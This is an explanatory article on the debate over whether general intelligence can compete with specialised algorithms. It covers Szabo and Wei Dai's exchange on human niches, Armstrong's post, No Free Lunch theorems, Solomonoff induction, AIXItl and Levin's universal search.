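# General intelligence versus specialised algorithms, and the puzzle of the niches humans occupy

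## Szabo's claim and Wei Dai's question

General intelligence is the ability to perform well, or to learn to perform well, over a wide range of tasks under real limits of time, memory and data. A specialised algorithm does well on a narrow class of tasks because someone has built facts about that class into it. A route planner, for example, contains a road map and a fast way of finding short paths through it, and is useless for anything else. Within its class of tasks, the specialised method usually wins, as a calculator does against a clever person at multiplying ten-digit numbers. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers disagree about whether this is an argument against artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people over most cognitive tasks. Biologists have a similar disagreement about generalist species, and psychologists about the make-up of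 the human mind.

Nick Szabo and Wei Dai both studied computer science at the University of Washington, took an interest in economics and security, and came up with similar ideas about digital money, as Dai recounted in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012). Szabo concluded that specialised machines would beat any general intelligence in the market. Dai replied by asking why, if specialists win, specialised organisms had not already taken the niches, or ways of making a living, that humans now occupy.

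### The market argument

Szabo made the claim in a blog essay on the Singularity, the idea that self-improving machines will bring a change so deep that no one can predict what follows. The argument rests on the division of labour. Adam Smith observed in the eighteenth century that workers produce far more when they split a job into narrow parts than when each does the whole job, and that they specialise further as the market grows. Modern economies are extremely specialised, and Szabo thought an all-purpose intelligence ran completely counter to how they work.

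Szabo argued that the history of computing fits this pattern. Engineers mechanised mental skills one at a time: arithmetic with mechanical calculators, then Boolean logic, then accounting and linear algebra with the mainframes of the 1950s and 1960s, then typesetting. Each skill went through its own period of exponential improvement, but intelligence as such did not. In 1900 people took fast mental arithmetic as a sign of intelligence. Machines now do quadrillions of additions for every one that a person does, and people hardly think about it. Szabo expected AI to continue this way, as many programs that are each excellent at one task and very poor at everything else. Even if a general intelligence could exist, he wrote, the specialised machines "would soundly beat it in the marketplace".

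In the discussion below the essay, Szabo went further and predicted that by the time anyone builds a general AI, specialised software will do nearly all intellectual work, and people will mostly entertain and comfort one another. He thought a general AI would lose in war as well as in trade, and that specialised programs would already have posed any danger it might pose, on a far larger scale. He supported this by arguing that fully general learning methods need exponentially more computing time than methods that start with some knowledge of their subject.

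The economic half of the case is weaker because division of labour is a fact about jobs, and the people who fill them have similar natural abilities. Smith himself thought that a philosopher and a street porter differ less by nature than by habit, custom and education; the same infant could have grown up to be a pin-maker, a notary or a midwife. So the productivity of a specialised economy is good evidence that specialised skills raise output, but much poorer evidence that a specialised learner, one that could never have picked up another trade, outperforms a general one.

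One reader of the essay made the related argument to Szabo that humans, though general and absurdly inefficient, already make a living using all those specialised tools, so a general AI would only have to earn back what it consumes. Szabo answered that humans are collections of special-purpose learning techniques, some inborn and some learned from parents, schools and jobs. He granted that people are much more general than their tools, but thought people were still a long way from AGI.

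### Dai's question

Szabo and Dai's exchange took place in 2012, in the comments on *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. The post linked to an essay in which Szabo warned against "Pascal's scams", movements that ask people to act on tiny and badly founded probabilities of enormous outcomes. He counted worry about AGI among them. His main reason, which he gave under the account name nickLW, was that basic economics and computer science make specialised algorithms generally far superior to general ones. He added that the effects of specialised algorithms, good and bad, arrive gradually, so people can watch them and deal with them one by one.

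The first, obvious objection was that a general AI need not compete with specialised algorithms, since it can adopt or invent one whenever it needs to. Szabo replied that choosing algorithms is itself a specialised skill. Someone who chooses well in one field may choose badly in another, so the software that chooses algorithms will also come in many narrow kinds, and markets will select among these programs with no single mind in charge. This reply is fair for existing algorithms, but buyers can sort good methods from bad only after somebody has invented them, and Dai pressed Szabo on this point.

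Dai pointed out that humans are not very good at inventing algorithms, so many useful ones remain undiscovered and people still do many jobs that an algorithm could do. That could still be true when someone creates a general AI smarter than a human, such as an upload (a running software copy of a brain) of the mathematician John von Neumann at ten times human speed. At a minimum, many people would then suddenly lose their jobs, and the AI or its makers could even take over the world. Szabo expected that whenever somebody builds an AGI, it will be "extremely inferior" to the algorithms of its day at any particular task, including learning and choosing algorithms, and that humans will long since have lost every job except those that need another human for emotional reasons. A participant named Nesov objected that someone might invent AGI early, before specialised algorithms had advanced that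 far.

Szabo based the forecast on what economists have observed about the effects of specialisation and what computer scientists have found by comparing specialised algorithms with general ones. Dai accepted this evidence but asked, given the benefits of specialisation, "how do you explain the existence of general intelligence (i.e. humans)?" Dai also asked why organisms with more specialised intelligence had not already taken all the evolutionary niches that humans currently occupy.

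Dai's own answer was that generalised algorithms may well be less efficient than specialised ones where those are available. But specialised algorithms are hard to invent, "both for us and for evolution", so very often none is available. Dai added that Szabo did not seem to have responded to this argument.

Szabo did not answer the question about niches in the thread. Posting as nickLW, he wrote that he was far more confident in his forecast than in the argument that AGI is important, but that this was nowhere near being highly confident.

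### What the question proves

Dai's question is a compressed *reductio*. It takes Szabo's view of competition, draws out what that view seems to imply about the natural world, and reaches a false conclusion. The full argument is as follows.

1. Humans are generalists. They have no inborn method for most of the niches they now fill.
2. At the tasks of a given niche, a specialist in that niche outperforms a generalist.
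3. Whoever performs better at those tasks takes the niche, or keeps it.
4. For each niche that humans now fill, a specialist in it was already there when humans arrived.
5. Therefore humans fill none of these niches.

Line 5 is plainly false, so at least one of the four premises is false too. The argument gives no hint as to which.

Dai rejects premise 4, availability, and keeps the rest. People who explain the free niches differently, for instance by arguing that humans made many of them, often dispute the same premise. One could instead reject premise 2 and hold that a good generalist outperforms specialists at their own work. Or premise 3 might fail, because contests depend on more than task performance. A creature that can leave a failing niche for a better one may outlast a rival that performed better in the old niche.

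Denying premise 1 would not help Szabo much, though his remark about humans as collections of special-purpose techniques suggests that reply. Techniques that evolved among foragers include nothing specific to chemical engineering, and Szabo conceded that people are much more general than their tools. The same puzzle arises if premise 1 calls humans "a collection of techniques that evolved for other purposes" instead of "generalists". The mistake must therefore be in the premise about competition or the one about availability.

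The argument cannot establish that a generalist beats an existing specialist at the specialist's own task. Dai's answer is consistent with premise 2, as the history of arithmetic shows. Human clerks did arithmetic until calculators replaced them, even though the clerks had become no worse at it. Both Szabo and Dai could have predicted that a generalist would hold the niche until a specialist arrived.

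To conclude that AGI will not matter because specialists win, Szabo needs a version of premise 4 about the future, that a specialised program will already exist for every task worth paying for by the time anyone builds an AGI. His evidence about the productivity of specialists supports premise 2 but does not support this claim. Whether those programs will exist in time depends on how much work evolution, a learner or an engineer must do to find a specialised method before anyone can use it, and Szabo did not estimate that.

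The precedent from nature also doesn't settle the question in Dai's favour, because evolution searches slowly and without foresight. Programmers who see money in a niche might fill it within a few years, even if it stayed empty in nature for millions.

### The exchange with Armstrong

Two years later, Dai put the question again to a more sympathetic opponent, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), Armstrong asked whether people who worry about AI overestimate the probability of general intelligences. AI researchers had thought in terms of general intelligence since the 1950s, with repeatedly disappointing results, while narrow systems won at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and learned to drive cars. This was a fair account of AI up to 2014, but it has dated badly. Armstrong argued that humans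 are not very general either, since they are hopeless at predicting the behaviour of a random, complicated Turing machine (in effect, an arbitrary computer program). He raised the possibility that a generalist's performance would always turn out "pitifully inadequate as compared with a specialist". He remained convinced that general intelligence was possible and deserved the most worry, but he wanted the assumption examined.

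Szabo doubted, among other things, that constructing a general intelligence and letting it specialise is a good way to reach a goal in a particular domain. Dai answered that this assumption explains why evolution had not already filled all the economic and ecological niches that humans can specialise into with species of specialised intelligence. Without the assumption, another explanation is needed, and Dai asked whether there were any proposals. The point extends the one from 2012. If specialised methods are hard to find, a learner that can acquire them within a lifetime is very valuable, even if it starts out worse than a specialist at everything.

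Armstrong did not think the analogy with evolution was very informative. He said evolution had not produced a satisfactory general intelligence and that most animal intelligence is extremely specialised. He also said human intelligence may have developed mainly through competition among humans, a "Red Queen" race in which everyone must keep improving just to hold their place.

The Red Queen point doesn't seem to answer Dai's question. It is a theory of why human brains grew, whereas Dai asked why the niches were open to them once they had grown, and the niches were equally open whatever drove the growth. The remark about animals is harder for Dai to answer. If general learners are so efficient, we would expect evolution to have produced many of them, so a good explanation has to cover why such species are rare as well as why humans succeeded.

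Dai also objected to judging humans by whether they can predict random Turing machines, since nothing with limited computing power can. He argued that humans had been able to specialise in hundreds or thousands of domains, such as chemical engineering and programming, before evolution could produce a specialised intelligence for any of them. Armstrong conceded that humans are successful but not that their intelligence is general. He thought people rank low by any measure not built around humans, and that their success showed that "a minimum of understanding and planning go a long way", helped by the slow accumulation of knowledge in societies.

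Dai's examples, such as running a refinery, are strong evidence that humans can learn to do things far removed from anything in the species' past. But they are no evidence of a generalist defeating specialists, because no other organism was competing to run refineries.

The thread then turned to the returns to intelligence. One commenter argued that if a little understanding brings large gains, an evolving species will set off a technological explosion soon after it crosses some threshold, while it is still a poor general intelligence on an absolute scale. That would be a reason to think superhuman intelligence is not so hard to reach. Armstrong noted that this requires a stronger premise, that a little more understanding would bring large further gains. Another commenter cited von Neumann as evidence that general ability shows little sign of diminishing returns across the human range, and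 said it would be surprising if they set in just above his level. The response was that human abilities may go together only because specialised submodules happen to correlate in people. A mathematician does not use mathematics to understand friends, and the correlation need not exist in AI systems.

Von Neumann is weak evidence in any case. He was one man, remembered because he was exceptional, and the fields in which he excelled (pure mathematics, quantum theory, game theory, computing) have mathematics in common. His career may show how far a mind of the human type can surpass ordinary people, but it involves no comparison between a generalist and a specialist, so it hardly bears on Szabo's claim. Armstrong returned to that comparison in a small numerical model he added to the post, in which a lopsided intelligence can be the better one to build.

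### Generality relative to tasks and a budget

Armstrong and Dai disagreed partly about which tasks to count. Armstrong meant something close to universal intelligence, which is good performance averaged over all computable environments, an ideal that no finite system reaches. Dai meant tasks that a finite brain could do and that come up in making a living. The question of whether humans are "general" has no answer without some agreement on the tasks.

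Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives a formula that forces the choice into the open:

$$\mathcal{G}_{\mu}(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B)\right]$$

Here *A* is the agent, a person or a program. A task *τ* is an environment and a rule for scoring what happens in it. *B* is the budget, which limits computation, memory, number of trials, time and the use of outside tools. *Π* is the agent's expected score on a task within that budget, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, and *μ* is a probability distribution that fixes how often each task comes up. Generality is the agent's average score over tasks drawn from *μ*. Because the budget includes trials, an apprentice who starts out ignorant can still score well by becoming competent within the budget.

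A made-up example shows how much an agent's average score depends on *μ*. Suppose there are ten classes of task. A specialist scores 0.95 on one class and 0.05 on each of the other nine, while a generalist scores 0.6 on all ten. If the classes are equally common, the specialist averages 0.14 and the generalist 0.6. But if the specialist's best class makes up more than about 61 per cent of all tasks, the specialist has the higher average, even though neither agent has changed. This is the sense in which Majumdar holds that no notion of AGI is independent of a task distribution.

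An average can also overstate how general an agent is. An agent with a perfect score on six of the ten classes and zero on the other four averages 0.6, the same as the steady generalist, but few people would call the two equally general. Majumdar's stricter version uses the highest score that the agent reaches on at least a chosen share of tasks. If that share is 90 per cent, the steady generalist still scores 0.6, while the other agent scores zero.

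### Three claims in one sentence

"There is no general intelligence" can mean three different things, and the participants in this dispute slide from one to another without much notice.

The claim can mean that no method is best at every possible task, which is certainly true in some form. Armstrong cited the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no computable intelligence performs well in all environments. He called them uninteresting as far as they go, since an intelligence that did well in almost all or most environments would be enough. Majumdar reaches a similar conclusion from the definition of AGI as a universal problem solver. If the class of problems has no limits, it includes some that no algorithm can solve, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever halt. If the class is limited, the meaning of the definition depends entirely on where those limits are.

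It can also be a claim about mechanism, that the human mind is a bundle of special abilities with no general faculty behind them. A reference entry titled *general intelligence* argues the opposite. Humans have brains only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet they learn an enormous variety of things that no instinct prepared them for, which suggests some central capability. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) instead counts an agent as generally intelligent if it can reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of setting, and denies that this ability is a unified capacity. Majumdar's formula depends only on how an agent behaves, so a bundle of modules (mental mechanisms that each handle one kind of problem) and a single all-purpose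 faculty can get the same score.

Finally, it can mean that generalists lose in competition. Szabo needs this claim, but it does not follow from the other two. He correctly notes that many animals and machines perform feats of sensing and calculation that no human mind can match, which supports the view that humans are not best at everything. Yet humans own the machines and keep the animals despite this. A bundle of odd abilities can be enough to take a vacant niche, and losing to a pocket calculator at long division does not show that a mind lacks a strong central faculty.

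To judge the claim about competition, we have to specify which rivals are present and whose resources produced them. Majumdar's budget covers the resources an agent uses while it learns and acts, but not those that evolution or a team of engineers used to give the agent its starting state. A specialist therefore starts with knowledge of its field that isn't counted against it. Szabo's contest in the marketplace leaves out the same resources, and Dai's question is about them.

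## What generality costs in data

Szabo argued that specialised methods are generally far superior to general ones. If this is true of learning, general methods should need more data, since they have to learn from observations what specialised methods have built in. People most often cite the No Free Lunch theorem here, which Armstrong mentioned and set aside, but it does not favour specialists. Other results put a surprisingly low limit on the general learner's disadvantage, at least for idealised learners.

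### Counting the functions that fit

Suppose an unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. A learner has seen that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where it maps 0. Most people would guess 0.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses this example to prove a No Free Lunch theorem by counting. Sixteen inputs remain unseen, and the function could take any of 19 values at each, so 19<sup>16</sup> functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the observations. For each of the 19 possible outputs, exactly 19<sup>15</sup> of these functions send 0 to that output. In general, with *n* inputs, *k* possible outputs and *m* observations, *k*<sup>*n−m*</sup> functions fit the data, and *k*<sup>*n−m−1*</sup> of them take any given value at any given unseen input. A learner that treats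 all functions as equally likely therefore learns nothing about unseen inputs.

People guess 0 because they prefer the function *f*(*x*) = *x*. But the function *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), keeping only the remainder after dividing by 19, fits the same three observations and gives 9 for *x* = 0. Standard learning theory favours a small family of functions, because it is less likely to contain one that fits the data by accident. There are only 361 straight lines, compared with 130,321 functions of degree at most three. But Ebtekar and colleagues fix the first two coefficients of the cubic to get another family of exactly 361 functions that includes it, and the theory does not specify which small family to choose.

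So any learner that does better than guessing needs an inductive bias, a set of assumptions by which it prefers some explanations of its data to others. The first of these assumptions cannot come from experience, because the same count applies to learning assumptions from past problems, with each past problem as one observation and the next problem as the unseen input.

The same limit applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each wired to compute one function. Every day brings one input, and only the creatures that give the right output survive. After three days, every survivor's function fits all three observations. But if the first generation contained every function equally often, only one in 19 survivors will live through the fourth day, no better than chance. Natural selection can produce creatures that cope with new situations only because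 chemistry makes some functions, presumably the simple ones, much more common than others at the start.

### Why the theorem does not favour specialists

The best-known version of the theorem is about search, where an algorithm tries one candidate after another and looks for the lowest cost. Wolpert and Macready, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, announced that all such algorithms perform exactly the same when one averages over all possible cost functions. The published statement, in Wolpert and Macready (1997), *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, is:

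$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Here *f* is a problem, *m* is the number of different candidates tried, *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are any two algorithms, and *d* is the list of scores for the candidates tried. The probability of each list, summed over all problems, is the same for both algorithms. Across all problems, an algorithm that climbs hills is therefore no better at finding peaks than one that walks downhill, and whatever an algorithm gains on one class of problems it loses on the rest.

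A specialist and a generalist have the same average performance over all possible problems. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey of the field, illustrates this with performance curves for several classifiers, including a general-purpose one, and the area under every curve is identical. A generalist could still gain breadth without losing depth on the problems that matter, because nearly all possible problems are patternless and it could give up performance on those with no practical effect. In terms of Majumdar's formula for generality, the no-free-lunch theorem fixes the task distribution as uniform, which is not a distribution anyone faces in practice.

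Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, insists that the theorems were never meant as a reason to assume a uniform distribution over problems. He also warns against dismissing them because the real world is not uniform, since all algorithms also perform equally when averaged over all possible *distributions* of problems. Structure in the world helps only a learner whose bias matches that structure.

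Wolpert's best example is two scientists who have the same set of favourite learning methods and test each one on held-out data. The first then uses the method that did best, and the second uses the one that did worst. Without an assumption about the world, there is no formal reason to prefer the first scientist. Everyone does, but nobody has managed to write down the assumption that justifies it. Szabo's picture of markets choosing among specialised programs needs the same assumption, because a market also picks methods by how well they have done so far.

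### Problems that share structure

The theorem therefore leaves open whether one learner can do well on most problems people meet. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that it can, because real problems share a lot of structure. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Random data almost never has a short program. At most one string of bits in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself, but real datasets compress far more than that.

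Goldblum and colleagues tested the idea with convolutional networks, which are neural networks designed for images, with a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained the networks on these images. Neighbouring columns in such tables have no special connection, so the built-in assumption was useless or harmful. The networks still predicted well on rows they had not seen, and a mathematical bound based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their success.

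Language models are also biased toward simplicity. GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned number sequences probabilities that fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to generate them. Even untrained networks of the GPT-2 type, with random weights, produced simple, repetitive sequences more often than chance.

This is good evidence that "every field needs its own method" does not follow from "no method is best at everything". It does not show that a generalist matches a specialist, because the experiment with tables did not compare against the best methods for tables.

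Goldblum and colleagues also calculated what it costs to choose a method when one does not know which will suit the problem. Suppose that an engineer picks the best of 100 million trained models by testing them all on 20,000 held-back examples. With more than 99 per cent probability, the winner's error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the test. The engineer needs so few examples because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. (Testing 100 million models would take absurdly long, and they call the procedure impractical.)

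Ebtekar and colleagues do not disagree with this work, but they ask what the complexity is low relative to, and why a learner should expect it to stay low. An appeal to past success is itself an inference from experience, so the counting argument applies to it too. Wolpert similarly argues that a preference for short programs is a particular assumption about the world, and that results that follow from it are consistent with No Free Lunch. Both are right about the logic, but this hardly matters for the dispute between Szabo and Dai, because neither side doubted that the world is regular enough to learn about.

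### A generalist made of experts

The logarithm in the engineer's calculation also appears in a result about learners that combine the predictions of many experts. An expert here is any program, however specialised, that predicts the next item of a sequence.

Let the data be a sequence of bits, *x*. Before each bit, a predictor *ν* assigns probabilities to 0 and 1. Its loss on that bit is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability it assigned to the bit that occurred. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was one half, 2 bits if it was one quarter, and zero if it was 1. The predictor's total loss is *L*(*ν*, *x*) = −log<sub>2</sub> *ν*(*x*), where *ν*(*x*) is the product of the probabilities it assigned to the bits that occurred.

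Now give each expert *ν<sub>i</sub>* a starting weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, with weights that add up to at most 1, and build a generalist from the weighted average:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\, \nu_i(x)$$

None of the terms in the sum is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one of them, and *ξ*(*x*) ≥ *w<sub>i</sub>ν<sub>i</sub>*(*x*). Taking −log<sub>2</sub> of both sides gives:

$$L(\xi, x) - L(\nu_i, x) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}$$

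The left side is the generalist's regret, which is how much worse it does in total than the expert it is compared with. The bound holds for every expert and every sequence, even one an adversary chose, and it does not depend on the sequence's length. To achieve this, the generalist only has to multiply each expert's weight, after each bit, by the probability that the expert gave to that bit, and then rescale the weights.

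With 1,024 equally weighted experts, the generalist loses at most log<sub>2</sub> 1,024 = 10 bits more than the best expert, however long the data run. Over a million predictions, that is at most a hundred-thousandth of a bit each. A generalist can reach this limit. There are 1,024 patterns of ten bits, so suppose that each expert is certain of a different opening pattern, and that the expert with the right opening also predicts every later bit correctly. Half the experts predict that the first bit will be 0 and half predict 1, so the generalist gives each a probability of one half. It loses 1 bit, and half the experts are ruled out. The same happens with each of the next nine bits. One expert is then left, and the generalist copies its predictions and loses nothing more.

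The premise about specialists' performance in Dai's *reductio* holds for this generalist, at least in the sense that the best expert never does worse than it, because an average cannot be larger than its largest member. But the best expert's lead stops growing, and it depends very little on how many kinds of specialist the generalist has to cover. Doubling the number of experts adds one bit to the bound on that lead, and a million experts bring it to about 20 bits.

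The comparison is with the single expert that is best over the whole run. If a different specialist is best at each job, a generalist that moves between jobs may have to reset its weights for each one. It could then lose 10 bits per job, or 1,000 bits over a hundred jobs.

A ten-bit loss may also matter more in some settings than in others. All of it can fall in the first ten predictions, when a new firm or a young animal is least able to withstand mistakes. Somebody must also have found the 1,024 experts before the generalist could combine them, a task Dai said evolution and human inventors are bad at.

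### Solomonoff induction and universal intelligence

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that uses every possible program as an expert, so it needs no ready-made list of experts. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) describes the method and its problems in detail. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of roughly 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. Putting this weight into the bound gives a regret of at most about ℓ bits, plus a constant.

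A learner that starts without knowing which specialist it needs thus loses, in total, at most about as many bits as that specialist's program contains. For a one-kilobyte program, this is about 8,000 bits, however long the data run. If a computable process generates the data, the learner's predictions also converge on the true probabilities.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the same weights to define intelligence, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their measure grew out of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, and it covers acting as well as predicting:

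$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{e} 2^{-K(e)}\, V_e^{\pi}$$

Here *π* is the agent, *e* ranges over all computable environments, *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K*(*e*) is the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment.

Unlike Majumdar's formula, this measure fixes the task distribution and sets no budget. An environment whose program is 20 bits longer counts for about a millionth as much, so the average covers everything but depends mostly on very simple worlds. A chemical plant or a law office would need an enormous program and so has almost no weight. An agent could in principle score well on this measure and be unable to do any job. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, add that the measure is computable only in the limit, so building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

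### Is simplicity a neutral standard?

These constructions prefer short programs, which their defenders present as Occam's razor, the maxim that one should keep the simplest theory that fits the observations. Samuel Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), write that few people debate the razor's validity and that the hard part is making it precise. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects their use of Occam's razor to justify the weights.

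A more technical objection is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Sven Neth gives an example in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022). On a "natural" universal machine, a string of zeros has a shorter program than a string of zeros followed by ones. On a "gruesome" machine, the string of zeros has the longer program. After a long run of zeros, the first machine favours another zero and the second may favour a one, and nothing in the theory makes the first machine the right choice.

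Defenders reply that any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so the disagreement disappears as data accumulate. This is true in the limit, but I would not rely on it in an argument about competition, which takes place over finite stretches of data. Sterkenburg points out that for any particular finite sequence, the ratio between the probabilities two machines assign can be anything.

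Solomonoff came to accept the dependence on the choice of reference machine. According to Eray Özkural, in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), Solomonoff found an objective machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information, which he thought a learner needs. Özkural would use the physical universe as the reference machine.

Sterkenburg goes further and doubts that simplicity contributes anything to the theory. The guarantee follows from giving every program *some* positive weight, and one can describe the same predictors without mentioning short programs. He also notes that any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction on a suitably chosen machine. Ebtekar and colleagues see preliminary evidence that the leading AI systems roughly approximate it, but that claim has little content unless someone fixes the machine independently.

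### What a specialist must already contain

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that there is no absolute notion of simplicity and use accessibility instead. A learner has an information vantage point, *q*, which is everything it can look up. For a program on a networked computer, this includes the installed software and the web. *Hamlet* is a long text, but anyone who owns a copy can refer to it in three words. Programs that are short *given q* get high weights, and the resulting predictor is *M<sup>q</sup>*. This also deals with the choice of language, since a learner can look up any language it has access to. However, the standard is no longer the same for every learner.

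Let *μ<sub>p</sub>* be a rival that predicts by running a program *p*. The amount of information that *p* contains about the data *x*, beyond what is in *q*, is:

$$MI^q(p:x) = \log_2 \frac{M^{p \oplus q}(x)}{M^q(x)}$$

The predictor in the numerator can read both *p* and *q*. The formula therefore gives the number of bits that the universal predictor would save on *x* if it could read the specialist's code. Theorem 3 of the paper is then:

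$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \le MI^q(p:x) - MI^p(q:x) + c$$

The constant *c* depends only on the reference computer. A specialist can beat the universal predictor by at most the information its code already contains about the data. The subtracted term, which is the information available to the generalist but not the specialist, reduces that possible lead. The bound holds because a universal predictor given *p* could run it and do almost as well as the specialist. The specialist's lead therefore cannot exceed what the universal predictor would gain from being given *p*, apart from the constant.

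Suppose a firm's forecasting program includes ten years of private sales records, and reading the program would save the universal predictor 5,000 bits on next year's sales. The universal predictor can then fall behind the program by at most about 5,000 bits without access to it, and by at most the constant with access. The program's length no longer matters. For example, a huge table of random numbers unrelated to sales would make the program longer without giving it any advantage.

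A companion theorem shows that a short design procedure, even one that uses random numbers, cannot on average produce a program with much more information about unseen data than the procedure contained. Barring luck, a specialist with a large lead must therefore have got the relevant information beforehand, from natural selection or an engineer. Majumdar's budget leaves this information out, and Theorem 3 measures it in bits.

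### A learner that nobody can build

The discussion so far concerns a predictor that no computer can run. Hilary Putnam found the reason in 1963, while criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a sequence in which each bit is one to which the predictor gave a probability of a half or less. The predictor loses at least 1 bit at every step. But the sequence is computable, so another program can predict it perfectly by repeating the calculation that generated it. Therefore, for every generalist that anyone could build, there is a specialist that outperforms it on some sequence by a margin that grows without limit.

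Solomonoff's predictor escapes Putnam's argument only because its predictions are not computable. A computer can produce better and better approximations to them, but it can never determine how close they are. Adding Putnam's rival to a computable mixture of experts makes the mixture slower to run, and the enlarged mixture has a new rival.

This matters more in war or trading than in predicting weather or soil, because an enemy, or a trader with a copy of a competitor's software, might deliberately create situations in which a particular forecaster fails.

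The guarantee also depends on how predictions are scored. A learner that predicts probabilities can hedge, but many decisions are either right or wrong. If each prediction must be 0 or 1, Putnam's construction yields a sequence on which the universal predictor is wrong every time, while one of two trivial experts, "always 0" and "always 1", is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues state this limit and suspect that such sequences would not arise naturally.

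The largest omission is time. Under Theorem 3, a method counts as accessible if a short program would eventually find it, however long that takes. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that with infinite computation perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. By that standard, a specialised method that would take a billion years to find counts as already available to the generalist.

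## What generality costs in computing time, and what it costs to find a specialist

A generalist that combines 1,024 experts loses at most 10 bits more than the best of them, but it has to run all 1,024 at every step. If it combines all programs up to 40 bits long, it loses about 40 bits more than the best program and has to run roughly a trillion programs. Generality therefore requires little extra data but can require a prohibitive amount of computing time, which is the subject of Szabo's technical argument.

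### Szabo's running-time argument

In the discussion below his essay on the Singularity, Szabo used AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, as his model of a general intelligence. Hutter also designed a time-limited version that a computer could run in principle, but Szabo objected that it needs time exponential in the size of the environment it analyses. By comparison, breaking public-key cryptography takes less than exponential time in the length of the key, and most practical algorithms take polynomial or even logarithmic time. Someone who knows useful things about an environment in advance can therefore often solve problems in it exponentially, or even doubly exponentially, faster. Szabo thought this proved for intelligence what Adam Smith had observed about the benefits of specialisation in economies.

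Hutter's own analysis, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, puts the exponential in a different place. The time-bounded agent, AIXI*tl*, limits the programs it considers to length *l* and the time each may run to *t* per cycle, where a cycle is one action and one observation. Before it acts, it goes through every possible proof up to a fixed length and keeps the programs within the length limit that provably never overestimate their future reward. In every cycle it runs all the programs it kept, each of which outputs an action and an estimate of the reward, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

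Each cycle takes time proportional to 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t*, where *l* is the length of the candidate programs. The exponent does not depend on the size of the environment, and ten times as many cycles take only ten times as long. The agent is still unusable. If *l* is 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, 2<sup>*l*</sup> has 302 digits, and the initial search through proofs takes far longer still. Hutter himself calls the factor of 2<sup>*l*</sup> unreasonably large.

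AIXI*tl* does not become faster as its observations rule out more environments, although one reader suggested to Szabo that AIXI would. It keeps running every candidate program in every cycle, because a program that has done badly so far may turn out to be the best one later.

Szabo's argument therefore works against AIXI*tl*, but this agent is an extreme case that assumes almost nothing and searches blindly. In the same discussion, Szabo described evolutionary algorithms, which breed better and better candidate solutions, as "very general techniques that actually work". He said they often find a good answer early and then slow down, and they need an accurate simulation of the problem. These limits are serious, but they are not an exponential penalty for being general.

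For some tasks the penalty for generality is quite small. A comparison sort can sort any items that have an order, and it takes about *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* steps for *n* items. Radix sort works only on things like numbers and short strings, and its steps grow roughly in proportion to *n*. With a million items, log<sub>2</sub> *n* is about 20, so radix sort is faster by a factor of 20 at most, if the steps take the same time. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on what complexity theory implies for AI, cites Timsort, which runs faster when its input is already partly in order. Timsort can still sort everything else, so it gains this speed without losing generality.

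Szabo's comparison also leaves out work that somebody did earlier. Finding a name in a sorted list of a million takes about 20 steps, because each step halves the remaining list. In an unsorted list it takes half a million steps on average. Szabo had this kind of exponential advantage in mind, but sorting the list takes about 20 million steps, and someone also had to invent the method.

### Levin's universal search

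In the early 1970s Leonid Levin found a general method whose running time includes the time spent finding the right algorithm. He recalls noticing that constructions similar to those of Kolmogorov and Solomonoff gave an algorithm for a tiling problem that was optimal up to a constant factor. Since every search problem can be translated into that tiling problem, the result applied to all of them.

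The method needs a problem whose answers are quick to check. Factoring is an example, because finding the factors of a large number is hard but multiplying them is easy. *Universal Search* (2003), a post on a blog about computational complexity, explains it in this way:

1. List all possible programs.
2. Give the first program half of the computing time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on.
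3. Whenever a program outputs a candidate answer, check it.
4. Stop as soon as an answer passes.

If the fastest factoring program is number *i* on the list, this search takes at most about 2<sup>*i*</sup> times as long as that program, and it works without anyone knowing which program that is.

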